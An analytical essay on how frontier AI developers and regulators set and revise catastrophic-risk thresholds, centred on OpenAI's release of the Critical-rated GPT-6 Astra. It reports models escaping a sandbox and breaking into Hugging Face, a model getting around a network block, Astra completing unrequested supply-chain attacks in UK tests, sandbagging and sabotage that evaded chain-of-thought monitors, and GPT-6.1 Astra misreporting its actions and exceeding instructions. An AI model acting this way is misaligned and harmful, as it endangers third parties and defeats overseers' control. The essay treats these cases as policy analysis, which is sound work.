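A company can respond to its own breach by relaxing the rule, as Anthropic did in 2024. Its first policy required tests at least every three months, and it completed one round three days late. It said the delay had improved the tests, then extended the interval to six months. It had also replaced some tasks named in the policy without amending it, and conceded that one could read this as a breach. Both decisions may have been sensible, since rushed tests are less reliable, but Anthropic itself judged that the breaches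 were minor and chose the remedy.

Google DeepMind's procedure is less specific. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company promised periodic reviews and named internal councils to approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold, but it did not assign any of them to approve new thresholds. As of 17 April 2026, it had added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas to supplement the existing critical levels, according to an update to its announcement of the framework's third version (Google DeepMind, 2025).

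None of the three companies has promised to judge a model by the thresholds in force when its training or testing began, so a company could change a threshold partway through assessing a model. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons two weeks before it published its findings on Mythos 5. A company could avoid this problem by applying each revision only to models whose training starts after it. It could still apply a stricter threshold at once, because that wouldn't make it easier for a model to pass.

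### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they apply safeguards and what thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

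The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
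- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore cannot use this exemption because a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions. In this respect, the legal definition is stricter than the marginal-risk comparisons some developers make.

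California's SB 53 requires developers to choose their own thresholds and makes them liable for breaking their own frameworks, but it does not limit how much catastrophic risk they may take. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the AI news site TensorFeed. For a company that would lose $1 billion from a month's delay, the maximum penalty for one violation would be 0.1% of that loss.

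Rewriting the framework is even easier. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, so it can apply a weaker threshold to a model before the public learns of the change. The penalty for breach also gives companies a reason to write vague commitments, because a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards is harder to break than a promise to halt training at a particular test score.

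New York came closer to setting a legal limit. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that would have forbidden a large developer to release a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could not have avoided that rule by amending its own policy. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban and largely follows California's law. It requires developers to set thresholds and penalises them for breaking their own frameworks. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

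Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, which make a breach easier to discover, though they don't set a limit on risk either. Under California's law, outsiders depend heavily on what a developer publishes and on employees who report violations. An auditor who can see the test results could check whether a model scored below the company's threshold. But if the threshold depends on words such as "meaningful", the auditor can confirm only that the company considered the question and reached an answer.

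### Risk acceptance under the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further than the state laws because its signatories agree to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Systemic risks are the EU's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. For each one, a signatory defines measurable tiers, usually based on a model's abilities, explains why it would accept the risk at each tier, and adds a safety margin. If it doesn't judge the risks acceptable, it must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

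This has the form of a risk cap, but the signatory chooses the cap. METR (2025) published a framework template, based mainly on the Code, with example wording and placeholders for a company to fill in. One section covers how the company decides that a risk is acceptable, and another is for estimates of when its models will reach higher tiers. Those estimates could make it easier to spot when a company revises a tier for its own convenience. For example, if a company has forecast that its models will reach a tier in March and it relaxes that tier in February, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can ask the company to explain the change.

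Signatories must also give the AI Office the full text of their frameworks, including updates, and record how and why they changed them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but following it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, which is enough to affect a decision about whether to delay a release.

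| Rule | Does it limit risk directly? | Must developers set thresholds? | What happens if they break them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | Yes | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | No; the final version dropped a ban on unreasonable risk | Yes | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable | Yes, with reasons | They lose a means of showing compliance with the AI Act, which carries fines |

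### OpenAI's legal version of its thresholds

OpenAI tries to meet California's and the EU's requirements with one document, its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. The chapters follow the Code closely, covering how OpenAI identifies and analyses systemic risks, decides whether to accept them and defines tiers, then safety measures, security, model reports and the allocation of responsibility. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four risks that the Code requires signatories to assess. This requirement probably explains why manipulation returned to OpenAI's published policies a year after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework.

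The document also draws on California law. Its section on "critical safety incidents" uses a term from SB 53, and its figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage match California's. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI uses these figures to define systemic risk, a European term.

In its announcement, OpenAI said that the newer document applies "relevant parts" of the Preparedness Framework, which also contains practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". OpenAI did not carry over the instruction to halt development at Critical. If the newer document is the framework that SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow, the company could ignore the halt clause without breaching that duty. It might still be penalized under another section of the act, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic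 risk but exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

Anthropic also has a separate document for SB 53, its Frontier Compliance Framework. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* takes this as evidence that a company will make one submission for the law and another "for real". A reasonable argument for the practice is that if every voluntary promise could lead to a fine, companies would promise only what they were certain to deliver, and the public would lose the more ambitious commitments. The drawback is that the strictest promises then have the weakest enforcement.

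### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed that developers should no longer set their thresholds alone.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for American legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out in detail:

- Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they begin to train it and when they begin to use it internally, as well as before its release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
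- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test and audit the models. Authorities could block a model's training, internal use or release if it posed a risk unacceptable to society.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
- After training a model that was much more capable than earlier ones, a company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. An agency could extend the wait.
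- Authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a given level of capability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level.

The last principle would turn the if-then commitment into law. The authorities, not the company, would have the power to waive or rewrite the standard. Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan voluntarily, but its waiting period is 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants Congress to impose.

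In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei as wanting federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the new rules. Liability would give a company a reason to exceed the legal standard when it knew the standard was inadequate.

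A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that progress past each of a series of capability thresholds "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". This would place the burden of proof on the developer, as Anthropic's policy did until February 2026. The criteria for passing the first threshold would concern how reliably people can monitor what a model is doing, because OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the proposal to an essay of 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He called on developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on the improvements in monitoring they would need before each threshold.

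Altman and Brockman were less specific than Amodei about enforcement. Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot" in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The proposal does not settle who would judge a developer's demonstration or what would happen to a company that went ahead without one.

### Whether common rules would answer the competitor argument

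If a regulator could also block a careless rival's model, a company could no longer argue that holding back its own would achieve little. OpenAI's essay makes a similar point about competition. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards, and says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Under a common rule, its rivals would have had to meet the same conditions.

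Common rules would also make some existing promises more effective. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' precautions depends on strong evidence about those precautions, which it often cannot get. Mandatory audits could provide that evidence, and Anthropic would then have to delay a model whose safeguards were worse than its competitors'. OpenAI would find it harder to use its exception for careless competitors, because a competitor that met the legal standard would probably have comparable safeguards.

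The argument would still hold wherever the rules did not apply. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers build AI above a specified level of capability "within a given jurisdiction". The paper's longer-term plan puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but it accepts that starting with domestic regulation may be better in practice. American rules would not bind a Chinese developer, and OpenAI has warned that models from around the world, including open ones, will increasingly approach the frontier and become widely available.

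Donald Trump has argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China could catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei, the head of Anthropic, responds that China's progress should be slowed too. He would stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off China's remote access to data centres, and protect model weights from theft. American companies would then have a larger lead, which they could use to proceed more cautiously.

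A company that trained two major models a year would wait a total of four to six months, while Amodei puts the American lead at no more than about six to twelve months. This comparison overstates how much of the lead would be lost, because other work could continue during each wait. Still, the plan depends heavily on the export controls. If they failed, American companies could cite Chinese developers as a reason not to wait, as they now cite one another.

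### Measuring a shared threshold

OpenAI wants to base the shared thresholds largely on perplexity. To calculate it, developers divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a passage has N tokens and the model gives the correct *i*th token a probability *p*ᵢ, the perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln *p*ᵢ). A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. A lower perplexity means better predictions, so a model would cross a threshold by falling below it.

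Perplexity depends on how the developer divides the text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one company divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 150. If the first model's perplexity is 8, the second's is 8^(100/150), or 4, so the second model looks much more capable. Measuring perplexity per character would make the results comparable, provided every company used the same passages and none had trained on them.

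Pachocki acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to a TechCrunch report that InfoCom relays. A developer could therefore keep its underlying model just short of a threshold and make it far more capable by teaching it to reason. Outsiders cannot verify the scores that OpenAI has published because they come from its internal code. OpenAI would use other evaluations alongside perplexity. These would help with reasoning models but bring back the disagreements that a single number was meant to avoid.

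### Who would enforce it

A legal threshold also needs an agency with the power and staff to apply it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a June proposal for mandatory pre-release testing by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release a model if the tests were not finished by a deadline. If CAISI could complete eight evaluations a year and companies released twenty models, twelve would reach the public without a completed test. The institute adds that, with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessments might be faster than building a new industry of private assessors.

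Amodei's plan would let the authorities block a model, but to know when to intervene they would still need reliable information, including from evaluators who can see the relevant data. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a company could not manipulate if it wanted to. thezvi also notes that developers have so far not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

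An official with the power to block any "unacceptable" model could use it to favour one company or punish another. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that the regulator would become the single point of failure in Amodei's plan, because Amodei proposes ways to keep AI aligned but none to keep officials aligned. Le Pogam also expects established companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to "block or deter" the deployment of dangerous models, but also wants to avoid "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power".

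Officials would have less of this discretion if they had to follow clear procedures and publish their standards before reviewing a model. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that the rules should cover only models capable of posing catastrophic risks, with revenue and spending thresholds to identify very large developers. That would spare most newcomers the cost of compliance, but it would not stop large companies from influencing the rules. Detailed standards also go out of date, and an agency may be slower than a company to revise them, although it has the advantage of not earning money from the models it approves.

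Others think Amodei would leave too much power with the companies. In September, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) questioned whether the industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but he names no test that would lead it to that conclusion.

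Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Companies could not amend such a ban, or claim an exception by citing a system's benefits or a competitor's actions, unless Congress changed the law. Someone would still have to decide, preferably before a system was built, whether it was "too powerful for humans to control", in Casar's words.

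## OpenAI's Critical threshold and the release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had no reason to use its instruction to halt development until August 2026, when tests suggested that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. After warning the public, OpenAI suspended some of its training, tightened its security, concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold, and judged its new safeguards sufficient. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra 27 days after the warning. OpenAI could make all of these decisions itself under its Preparedness Framework.

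### From the first warning to release

OpenAI was already dealing with a security failure from July, when several of its models escaped from a sandbox during an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Astra was not one of those models. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided for each workload whether it could safely resume.

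On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and announced this the next day. It began to require isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet these requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

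On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced further pauses. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Some training and testing of Astra met the new security standard and went ahead, but "a significant number" of workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems, and safety and alignment work would move first. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said teams could not proceed until their training runs met the requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first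 time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety.

OpenAI restarted the large run for future versions of Astra on 28 August. On 1 September, it designated Astra as Critical and, in the same post, judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The release began on 3 September.

OpenAI calls Astra the most capable model it has broadly deployed, but at first it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. It planned to give defenders wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk. Monitors also check Astra's reasoning and actions while it works, and can stop a task that looks unauthorised. OpenAI warned customers that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

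### The evidence that Astra was Critical

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have encountered some of the material during training, so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in a browser engine. Astra succeeded much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

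Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, an article on the limits of safety tests, links to a report that Astra also beat the British government's hardest cyber test in five hours.

OpenAI did not say which of the two Critical conditions Astra met, though its summary resembles the condition about breaking into "many" hardened critical systems. The published examples involve one browser, one operating system and one browser engine. These could count as many systems, because a flaw in a common browser exposes every organisation that uses it, but a company that wanted to avoid the designation could have argued that they were too few. OpenAI may also have had evidence it did not publish.

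### The evidence that the safeguards were sufficient

OpenAI had to protect against people misusing Astra and against the model taking harmful actions nobody had authorised. Its main published figure on misuse is that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Besides the model's refusals, OpenAI uses separate classifiers to screen for abuse and looks for suspicious accounts afterwards.

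The comparison with Astra's predecessor, Sol, is of limited use because Astra is the more dangerous model. If each harmful answer from Astra were about five times as useful to an attacker as one from Sol, that would cancel out the improvement in refusals. OpenAI's framework calls for setting a required level of effectiveness for each safeguard, but the 1 September announcement gives no such level for refusals, so readers cannot tell whether the improvement was enough. OpenAI was also still running a new wave of red-teaming when it announced that the safeguards were sufficient.

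OpenAI tested for unauthorised actions with a scenario based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol did so in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra's true rate could still be above zero. If there were 100 independent tests, for example, its result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.

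The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, got a less reassuring result. According to a September report by The Next Web, the institute ran a pre-release version of Astra in a full simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the model's assignment.

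| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreak requests refused (OpenAI) | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tests with an attempt on surrounding security systems (OpenAI) | 56% | None |
| Simulated runs with a completed, unrequested supply-chain attack (UK AI Security Institute) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Part of the gap between the two models in the British test may reflect skill, because the institute counted completed attacks and Astra is better at completing them. But skill cannot explain why Astra never attempted an attack in OpenAI's test and completed one in more than a quarter of the institute's runs. The results probably differ because the two tests put Astra in different situations. OpenAI had trained Astra to respect explicit safety restrictions, and the model may have learned to respect them in settings like the Hugging Face incident but behave less well elsewhere. The institute published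 its findings on 28 September, 25 days after the release began.

OpenAI has since warned against relying on any single kind of test. RBC-Ukraine reports that, according to the company, fixed tests cover only known problems and models can recognise a test and change their behaviour. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In one OpenAI study, models that were more inclined to reason about how they were being assessed followed warnings more often in real work than in comparable tests.

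#### Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

The monitors that watch for unauthorised actions rely partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reported that this reasoning had become less useful for catching bad behaviour. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests undetected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

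OpenAI gave reasons not to overstate the problem. Most of the evidence came from tests in which people told the model to hide, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra was concealing messages in ordinary text. It also thought the risk of evasion might be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

Even so, the finding makes some of OpenAI's other evidence harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The number of flags doesn't show whether Astra behaved better, as OpenAI's other tests suggest, or revealed less of what it was doing.

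In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported a different weakness. It described tests of attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning, which an attacker could use to train a second model with similar abilities and no safeguards. The attempts succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent of the time against a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The safeguards that OpenAI had judged sufficient therefore gave poor protection against one possible route to harm, although the result does not establish that anyone copied Astra's cyber abilities.

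### Was development halted?

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI stopped particular kinds of training and any work that failed the new security requirements, and let the rest continue. It did not announce a complete halt to work on the model before the release.

| Provision in version 2 of the framework | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Halt further development at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard | Paused some work from August; designated Astra only after describing new safeguards |
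| Additional safeguards for models forecast to reach Critical | Began to introduce them by 7 August, before the designation |
| Sufficient safeguards during the development of a Critical model | Required isolation, encryption and monitoring, and judged compliance itself |
| Update to the framework expected before any model reached Critical | Announced a rewrite on 18 August, but continued to use version 2 |
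| No release until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | Judged them sufficient on 1 September and began the release on 3 September |
| Possible relaxation if a competitor lacks comparable safeguards | Did not cite this exception in its posts on Astra |

Whether this complied with the halt clause depends partly on when the clause began to apply. The clause covers models that have reached Critical, and between 7 August and 1 September OpenAI's official position was that Astra might have reached that threshold. Read literally, the clause did not apply until 1 September. By then OpenAI could argue that it had already specified the safeguards, which would mean that no pause was required.

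Under a stricter reading, OpenAI should have halted all further development of Astra from 7 August until the new standard was ready. OpenAI had treated earlier models as High when it could not rule out that they were, and the case for caution is stronger at Critical, where the dangers are greater. OpenAI instead responded to its doubts about Astra by applying stricter security without stopping all development. Fortune blurred this difference by reporting that OpenAI had already "determined" in August that Astra presented a Critical risk.

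The two-week pause is also weaker evidence for the clause than it first appears. If the pause had ended by 18 August, when OpenAI described it, it must have begun by 4 August, before the company concluded that Astra might be Critical. In September, OpenAI said it had paused after the Hugging Face incident to harden the training systems. The threshold probably did not start the disruption, though it may have prolonged it.

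Other measures are easier to connect to the threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, but required it for other advanced models only during reinforcement learning and tests. It also reserved its strictest security for Astra and cyber-related work. The hold on the largest training run is harder to connect to the threshold, because OpenAI cited both Astra and the Hugging Face incident as reasons for slowing down.

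### Was there a Critical standard?

The halt clause applies until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security standards for the Critical level. In the April 2025 framework, OpenAI had specified them only for High. The framework's appendix lists security practices under six headings, from access management to independent audits, and pairs possible safeguards with ways to test them.

OpenAI published parts of an equivalent for Critical in its posts on Astra. On 18 August it described how it separates risky workloads from the internet, so that breaking into one would not by itself give access to other networks. It also described a monitoring system in which staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

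OpenAI came closest to publishing a standard in the 1 September post, in a section on the safeguards "required for critical capabilities". The section requires safeguards that robustly prevent attackers from using Astra against hardened systems and that rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. In these goals, "robustly" and "rapidly" leave as much to judgement as "sufficiently" does, and OpenAI set no minimum refusal rate or maximum time for containing an incident.

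OpenAI may well have a more detailed standard that it keeps private. Publishing every control could help an attacker, and the framework does not require OpenAI to publish the Critical standard. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI wrote such a standard before it tested the safeguards or adjusted it to fit the results. OpenAI could have settled that question without describing the controls by publishing the required scores and the date it set them.

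### The promised rewrite

OpenAI had expected to make the update before any model reached Critical, and it had some warning that the update might become urgent. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that its models' scores in hacking contests had risen from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent in November. The company first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and designated one as Critical seven months later.

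On 18 August OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* described this as a rewrite of a document dating largely from 2023. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra under the existing version. The update was therefore not ready by the time OpenAI had said it expected.

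No new version of the Preparedness Framework appears to have been available by early December. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September that it was still "working on a framework". Its safety news page, *Safety*, listed an updated guide to model behaviour and several reports on new models between 7 October and 9 November, but no new Preparedness Framework. In the meantime, OpenAI rated a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical.

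OpenAI changed its practices while the rewrite was pending. The September post proposed requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration because each new level of ability can bring unexpected behaviour.

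On 18 November, OpenAI set out a three-stage process of research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review to advance, and the Safety Advisory Group may review the decision. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that frontier models train without live internet access during research. Once employees begin to use a model, they can give it access to the internet, Slack and the company's code. The article also reports that a system called Control Room can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order.

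Under this process, a review takes place before each stage whether or not anyone has decided that the model is Critical, so a dispute over the word "many" cannot delay the review as it could delay a halt. But OpenAI still judges whether a model's protections are sufficient, so the problem of who decides remains. The framework also still applies, including the halt clause in version 2 if a model reached Critical in biology.

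### Benefits to defenders

The ability that lets an attacker exploit a software flaw also lets a defender find and repair it. OpenAI has used this argument for releasing capable models since before Astra. The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* reports that in January Sam Altman argued that companies should deploy current models quickly to make software safer before more powerful ones arrive.

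OpenAI made the same argument for Astra. On 7 August it wrote that such models should help defenders fix weaknesses before attackers find them, and on 1 September it called this help "a central pillar of our safety approach". It also expected the initial restrictions to be more inconvenient than it ultimately intended, which suggests it planned to loosen them as defenders gained access.

OpenAI cited these benefits to explain why it wanted to release the model and who should get the advanced features first, but not as a reason for accepting a higher risk. It based its finding that the safeguards were sufficient on its work to strengthen and test them, as the framework requires. On paper, at least, OpenAI followed a rule closer to a risk cap than to a cost-benefit rule.

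The separation is less secure than it looks, because help for defenders can be counted as a reduction in risk instead of a benefit. If releasing a model gave attackers 10 new ways into important systems but let defenders close 30 old ones, a panel that asked only whether the safeguards worked would count the 10. If the panel asked instead whether the world had become safer, it would also count the 30 and might approve a release with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's posts do not show that its Safety Advisory Group reasoned this way, but calling help for defenders a part of safety makes it easier to do so.

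Defenders' gains also depend on how quickly they can repair flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. It had sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed repairs. A model may find flaws faster than volunteers and companies can fix them, and anyone else with a similar model could exploit each flaw until it is repaired. This is a good argument for giving defenders access first, as OpenAI did with both models, but a weaker one for a broad release soon afterwards.

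### Two readings of the Astra release

On a favourable reading, the threshold worked as a conditional rule. OpenAI described the Critical level in 2025, recognised 16 months later that a model might fit the description, and told the public within a day. It accepted a designation that it could have disputed, delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and spent heavily on monitoring. It then released a model that refused many more dangerous requests than its predecessor did, and restricted the abilities that had caused the concern. In its framework, OpenAI had promised to put safeguards in place before releasing a Critical model, which it says it did, but had not promised to withhold such a model.

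Critics can point out that OpenAI had no published standard for Critical when it needed one, devised its requirements while developing the model, decided that it had met them, and began the release within four weeks of its first warning. It did so under a framework it had already said it would rewrite. California's attorney general has since sued the company, alleging that its culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The suit cites 80 incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, as evidence of a "loss of control".

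The two readings agree on most of the facts but differ over how much the threshold contributed. The Hugging Face incident would probably have led OpenAI to isolate its training systems and extend its monitoring even if Astra had been a weaker model. OpenAI did not publish its original planned release date, so the 27 days show how long the process took but not how long it delayed Astra. The threshold's clearest effects are the extra controls on Astra and the restrictions on its cyber abilities, which are real constraints but fall well short of what most people would call a halt.

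Outside assessors may eventually provide better evidence on the safeguards. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will investigate whether OpenAI could detect a model that was secretly working against it, which bears on Astra's reduced monitorability. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

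The assessors arrived more than two months after the release, and OpenAI has not given them a veto over future releases. Astra's case cannot show whether OpenAI would have kept to the threshold if the safeguards had fallen short, because OpenAI found that they had not. The company's most complete stop came later, when it suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got around a network block and reached the internet on 20 September. The reason for the suspension was this security failure, not a finding that a model had crossed a capability threshold.

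## Other models that were restricted, delayed or withheld

OpenAI's 11-day suspension was one of several decisions in 2026 to hold back a model or stop work on one. Each decision could have resulted from a written threshold, an incident or a general judgement about safety. The table covers six decisions by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

| Decision (2026) | Published reason | Part played by the framework | Benefits, competitors and governments |
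|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners (April) | The model can find and exploit unknown software flaws | None; the policy did not require the restriction | Early access helps defenders |
| Anthropic releases one model as Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for trusted partners (June) | The model is powerful in areas such as biology and cybersecurity | The threshold for known weapons covers the biological safeguards; no threshold covers cybersecurity | Trusted partners keep abilities that Fable 5 blocks |
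| Meta delays a Muse model (by September) | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | Mark Zuckerberg cited the delay while implying that the industry need not slow down |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (20 September to 1 October) | A model in training reached the internet | No clause in the reported reasons | OpenAI later said the pause had a competitive cost |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) | In tests, the model misreported its actions and exceeded its instructions | No clause in the reported reasons | OpenAI described a trade-off |
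| Anthropic postpones pretraining of its next model (announced 30 November) | The company wants time to protect the weights and improve alignment | No clause in the reported reasons | Amodei mentioned AI's benefits and the short lead over American and Chinese rivals |

The published reasons for restricting, delaying or withholding these models do not include a government request. However, government bodies tested Mythos Preview, and OpenAI was under legal and political pressure when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

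### Mythos Preview and a danger without a threshold

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not offer it to the public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic wanted defenders to have the model first, so it gave access to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used it only for cybersecurity.

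In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that this decision did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so it could not have required the restriction on those grounds. Anthropic judged that the catastrophic risks the policy does cover were low or very low. It thought, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from novel weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

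Anthropic also chose not to apply one of its written thresholds literally. At the time, the threshold for novel weapons covered models that could "significantly help" certain threat actors. Anthropic conceded that on a "very literal reading" Mythos Preview and many other models already did this, because they made such people more productive in general. It argued that this reading missed the danger the policy was meant to address, and said that it would probably revise the wording, which it did seven weeks later. Because Anthropic announced the likely revision two months before it published its findings on Mythos 5, there is less reason to suspect that it rewrote the threshold to suit that model. But it still relied on its own judgement both to read a threshold narrowly and to restrict a model for a danger that had no threshold.

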